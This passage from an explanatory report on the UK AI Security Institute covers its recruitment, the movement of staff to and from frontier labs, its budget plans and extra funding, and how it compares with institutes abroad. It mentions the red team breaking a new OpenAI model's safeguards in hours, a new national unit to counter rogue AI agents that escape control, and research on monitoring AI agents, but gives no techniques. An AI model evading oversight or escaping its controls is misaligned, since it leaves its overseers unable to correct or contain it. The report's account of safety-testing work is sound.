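A person on secondment works for the institute while still employed by another organisation. The institute's technical adverts mention secondments, and in May 2024 it announced a partnership that would allow secondments to and from its Canadian counterpart. It is unclear how many researchers have come on secondment from universities. None of the 15 senior appointments on the 2025 list was a secondment, whereas the Foreign Office brought in four professors on secondment in the same period.

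The institute's best-known academics joined in its first months, and Gal kept his Oxford post while working there. The later advert for cyber security researchers asked applicants to work at least four days a week and stay for at least 24 months. Few professors could do that without leave from their university. The institute may still make exceptions for senior people, but it now seems to rely mainly on its own employees.

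The San Francisco office was meant to widen the search for staff. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing our San Francisco office* said it would help to "hire more top talent", work closely with the US institute and meet more of the research community. According to Computer Weekly, the institute planned in May 2024 to open the office that summer and to hire a research director and a technical team first. The office would be close to OpenAI and Anthropic.

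There is little sign that San Francisco became an important recruiting base. The red team advert of September 2026 offered work in London or, where possible, in government offices in six other British cities, and did not mention San Francisco.

### Movement between the institute and the labs

The institute presents its staff's experience at frontier labs as a strength, and in its red team advert it promises applicants colleagues who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. These people know how the companies build and protect their models. But they may also have friends or former managers at the companies whose models they test, or may later work there themselves.

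The 24-month contracts make this worry more serious, because a researcher who will need a new job in two years may not want to offend the companies most likely to offer one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute also relies on the same companies' goodwill for access to their models. In September 2026 the White House asked the labs to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and 17 days passed before access was restored.

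Most of the best-known leavers, including Irving and Beaumont, have not gone to frontier labs, though Clifford has a role at Anthropic. Brigit Goebelbecker, who worked on the institute's strategy, became chief executive of the Cooperative AI Foundation in October 2026. Much less is known about where the engineers and junior researchers, who carry out most of the tests, go when they leave.

The main formal safeguard is the Business Appointment Rules, which govern the jobs civil servants take after they leave. The institute's human resources team handles these cases. Since October 2025 the Civil Service Commission, which helped the institute hire people quickly, has also advised on how departments apply the rules and scrutinised their decisions, according to its *New Recruitment Principles Training Workshops*.

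The institute says it can work with companies and still judge them independently. In its advert for a director, it asked for someone who could secure developers' cooperation "while maintaining independence and public trust". Davies told the New York Times that his team reports the weaknesses it finds to the companies, which try to fix them and come back with the results.

The institute's findings partly support this reply. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's and Google's, and its red team broke through the safeguards on a new OpenAI model in about six hours. Researchers protecting a former or future employer would be unlikely to produce such results. But the institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, so outsiders cannot check whether it is equally strict with every lab.

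## The budget and how it compares with institutes abroad

The government plans to spend £60 million a year on the institute until March 2030, and in October 2026 it promised a further £120 million. The institute is probably the best-funded body of its kind, although the companies whose models it tests can spend far more.

### The first £100 million

The initial £100 million of April 2023 was for all of the taskforce's work, including the parts that DSIT's policy officials kept when the institute opened. It is unclear how much of the money stayed with them, so the figure is a poor guide to the institute's first budget.

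In the founding paper, the government promised to keep funding at the taskforce's 2024/25 level each year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. It is hard to judge whether ministers kept that promise, because the institute's spending in 2023/24 and 2024/25 is unclear. If the £100 million lasted exactly two financial years and all went to the institute, the promised level was £50 million a year. The later plan of £60 million a year would then meet that level, even after inflation of 2 per cent a year.

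### The 2025 Spending Review

The Labour government gave the first clear figures in June 2025. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, set aside £2 billion for its AI Opportunities Action Plan, including £240 million for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. A new unit for supporting British AI companies was to get up to £500 million.

In October DSIT (2025) published plans to spend £66 million on the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, which it said would "maintain current operations". In cash terms, this was a 9 per cent cut after the first year.

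Of the nine research organisations and programmes DSIT listed, only the institute and Britain's contribution to EU research programmes were due to get less in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. The EU contribution was falling partly because a temporary guarantee scheme was ending. ARIA's budget would more than double, from £184 million to £400 million.

These are plans, and DSIT warned that actual spending might differ. It also reserved the right to move money between years and to withdraw it from work that was not delivering results. The institute's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 adds some uncertainty, though its budget presumably moved with it.

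Inflation will reduce the value of a flat budget. At 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy as much as about £56.5 million did in 2026/27. Measured from the £66 million of 2025/26, the real cut is about 16 per cent over four years. The 2 per cent assumption already looks low. In his *Budget 2026 speech*, the new chancellor, Healey (2026), told MPs that higher oil and gas prices had pushed inflation up, when forecasters had expected it to fall to the 2 per cent target. At 4 per cent a year, the final £60 million would be worth about £53.3 million in 2026/27 prices.

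The institute probably spends less of its budget on researchers' pay than one might expect. If it paid 100 technical staff its advertised maximum of £145,000, their salaries and pension contributions would cost about £17 million a year, before payroll taxes. After paying its other staff, it should still have a good deal left for computing, outside contractors and grants. It does not seem to publish a breakdown of its spending.

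### The extra £120 million

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the Treasury announced "an additional £120 million investment" in the institute. The money is for testing new AI systems, research and developing technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The sum equals half the four-year settlement and came a year after DSIT had planned only to maintain operations.

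It is unclear which years the money covers. If the Treasury leaves the existing £60 million in place and spreads the money evenly over the three years from 2027/28, the institute will have £100 million a year. If the Treasury instead spreads it over four years from 2026/27, the institute will have £90 million a year.

| Financial year | Budget planned in October 2025 | Same plan in 2026/27 prices, at 2% inflation | Cash budget if the £120 million covers three years from 2027/28 |
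|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66 million | £67.3 million | £66 million |
| 2026/27 | £60 million | £60 million | £60 million |
| 2027/28 | £60 million | £58.8 million | £100 million |
| 2028/29 | £60 million | £57.7 million | £100 million |
| 2029/30 | £60 million | £56.5 million | £100 million |

Either way, the new money should far outweigh the loss from inflation. At 2 per cent inflation, £100 million in 2029/30 would be worth about £94 million in 2026/27 prices. But Healey also plans a Spending Review in 2027, which could change the budget for the later years again.

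According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham asked the institute to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and offered its expertise to other countries and to AI companies. Some of the £120 million will therefore pay for new duties rather than improvements to existing work.

### Money that is not the institute's

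Burnham's office also said that the Budget had put "another £500 million" behind testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of public services. Only about a quarter of that is for the institute. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, gives the amounts for the main security measures:

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
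| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million |
| National Agentic Security Unit, to detect and respond to rogue AI agents | £40 million |
| Cyber security for public services | £24 million |

These add up to £479 million, so they are probably most of what Burnham's office was counting. The office also mentioned £200 million from the last Spending Review. That is less than the institute's own £240 million settlement, so the £200 million must refer at least partly to something else.

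The National Agentic Security Unit is the item closest to the institute's work, since both deal with AI systems that escape their intended controls. It is unclear whether the institute will run the unit or work alongside it. The biosecurity initiative includes a new laboratory, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for their models. These credits do not add to the institute's budget.

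Grants are harder to separate, because the institute both gives out its own money and runs funds that others contribute to. In 2025 it launched a £5 million Challenge Fund for outside researchers, with grants of up to £200,000 per project, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*.

The Alignment Project is larger. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) described it as a consortium distributing up to £27 million for alignment research. Partners provide some of that money, so adding all £27 million to the institute's budget would overstate public funding. One partner, OpenAI, said in February 2026 that it would contribute $7.5 million. Sharing a fund with a company whose models it tests is a little awkward for the institute, but the money goes to outside researchers and is small compared with the institute's own budget.

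The institute also benefits from computing that may not appear in its budget. The government promised it access to the AI Research Resource, a network of public supercomputers, when it was launched. One of these, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in July 2025, and the Spending Review included money to expand the network's capacity twentyfold. The institute's access to unreleased models is also valuable, but hard to price.

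### Institutes abroad

In October 2023 Sunak said that Britain's £100 million was more than any other country had put into AI safety. The claim still seems to hold for dedicated institutes, but the comparison is rough. Most of the foreign figures below date from 2024 or earlier, when governments were setting up the institutes, and some budgets have probably changed since.

The US Congress's spending law for 2024 allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI (about £7.5 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Canada's 2024 federal budget provided C$50 million over five years for a national institute. Singapore gave the role to an existing university laboratory, the Digital Trust Centre, which the government had founded in 2022 with S$50 million. Japan set up its institute inside the Information-technology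 Promotion Agency, a public body that already worked on computer security.

The European Commission initially gave its AI Office €46.5 million, largely by moving money from existing programmes. By 2025 it reported that the office had more than 125 staff.

| Body | Budget | Staff | Year of figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year, before the extra £120 million | About 200 | 2026/27 budget, June 2026 staff | DSIT; the institute's job adverts |
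| US CAISI | Up to $10 million a year (about £7.5 million) | Unknown | 2024 | US Congress |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set it up (roughly £40 million) | More than 125 | 2024 budget, 2025 staff | European Commission |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$10 million a year on average (roughly £5 million) | Unknown | 2024 | Canadian federal budget |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Unknown | Unknown | – | – |
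| Singapore AI Safety Institute | S$10 million a year if the S$50 million covers five years (roughly £6 million) | Unknown | 2022 | Singapore government |

On these figures, the British institute's budget is about eight times CAISI's and at least ten times those of the Canadian and Singaporean institutes. It would still be much larger than any of theirs even if all three had since doubled their budgets.

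The EU AI Office comes closest in size, but it does a different job. It enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office therefore needs lawyers and investigators, and it also has staff promoting the use of AI in Europe, so only part of it does technical safety work. The British institute has no law to enforce, so it can spend much more of its money on research, but it can't require companies to give it information, as the AI Office can.

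CAISI's budget also understates American capacity because CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a large measurement laboratory, and can call on experts elsewhere in the US government. By September 2026, US agencies were reviewing new models before release, and their spending on this would not necessarily appear in CAISI's budget. The United States may therefore now spend more than Britain on government testing of AI, even if no single American body has a bigger budget than the institute.

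The Singaporean figure covers a centre that also works on other kinds of digital trust, such as protecting privacy, so it probably overstates spending on AI safety. Canada's institute does much of its work by funding university research, which needs fewer government staff than testing models in-house.

In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT made the broader claim that the institute is the world's leading government capability for AI safety and security research. The institute's budget is consistent with that claim but cannot prove it. Better evidence is that it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by then and that other organisations use its Inspect software.

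### Whether the money is enough

The institute's budget is small compared with the resources of the companies it tests. OpenAI and Anthropic may give the biosecurity laboratory £200 million in credits, more than three times the institute's planned 2026/27 budget of £60 million (about $80 million). This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because credits cost the companies less than their face value. Some researchers can get pay packages of $2 million at AI companies, and the institute's entire budget would cover 40 of them.

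The institute arguably does not need a developer's budget. AI companies spend most of their money on training models and running them for customers, and the institute does neither on that scale. It tests finished models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, which a small team can do well. For example, its red team broke through a new OpenAI model's safeguards in about six hours.

This is a good reply for that kind of test, because one successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail. It is less convincing for tests meant to show that a model cannot do something. A model may fail a task because the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools, and a company or criminal with more resources might later get it to succeed. Ruling that out takes more staff time and computing, especially when the task would take a skilled person days.

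The reply is even weaker for research into controlling future systems, because the institute now studies alignment and ways of monitoring AI agents, and some of those experiments require training or modifying large models. The institute can explore ideas the labs neglect without matching their spending, as Irving suggested independent organisations could, but it has to choose its subjects carefully.

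More money would not give the institute a legal right to see models, and it could not have ended the 17 days in September 2026 when the labs were withholding new ones. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn about overstretching the technical staff, and a bigger budget would not help much with that if ministers kept adding duties faster than the institute could hire.

The institute's original budget of £60 million a year was probably enough for a respectable testing programme, but it left little room for growth as AI systems became more capable and the institute's duties expanded. With £100 million a year, the institute could do considerably more if it can recruit the staff.
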